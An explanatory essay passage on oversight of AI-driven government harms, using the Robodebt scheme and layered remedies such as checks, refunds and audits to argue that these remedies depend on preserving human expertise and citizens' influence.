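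The effects of these measures multiply. If avoidance prevents half the wrong demands, checks catch 60 percent of the rest, and refunds repair three-quarters of the remaining loss, only 5 percent of the original damage is left. But this calculation assumes the measures fail independently. If the agency has dismissed the officials who understood the rules, it may have nobody to run the trial, check the debts or work out the refunds.

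Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage may become permanent before society can adapt. They give the example of job losses that lead to political instability, which would be harder to repair than the first layoffs. They recommend that companies release new models in stages to give society time to adapt.

### Where the loop is weakest

Acting is the weakest part of the loop. In the Robodebt case, a tribunal member ruled in 2017 that the government had no legal basis for the scheme's debts, but the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. It conceded only in late 2019, when a recipient took it to court, and agreed the next year to refund 721 million Australian dollars. The public knew about the attack on Hugging Face within days, but months later the Commission was still gathering information. Gradual losses of human influence are harder to detect, but better figures alone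 would change little, because no measure in force requires anyone to respond when that influence falls.

Most of the remedies also depend on people's influence, which they are meant to protect. Lawyers, journalists, judges and welfare recipients all helped to end Robodebt. An outside audit needs experts who can tell when a company is wrong, and a fine needs a government willing to confront a powerful firm. Redistribution needs a government that still has reason to listen to its citizens.

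Some remedies help preserve that influence. Officials who regularly decide a sample of cases without AI keep the skill to judge its work. Citizens can make an agency respond if they are able to take it to court. Protecting experienced officials and independent judges comes first because governments can't replace them quickly, whereas they can still introduce refunds after a harm.
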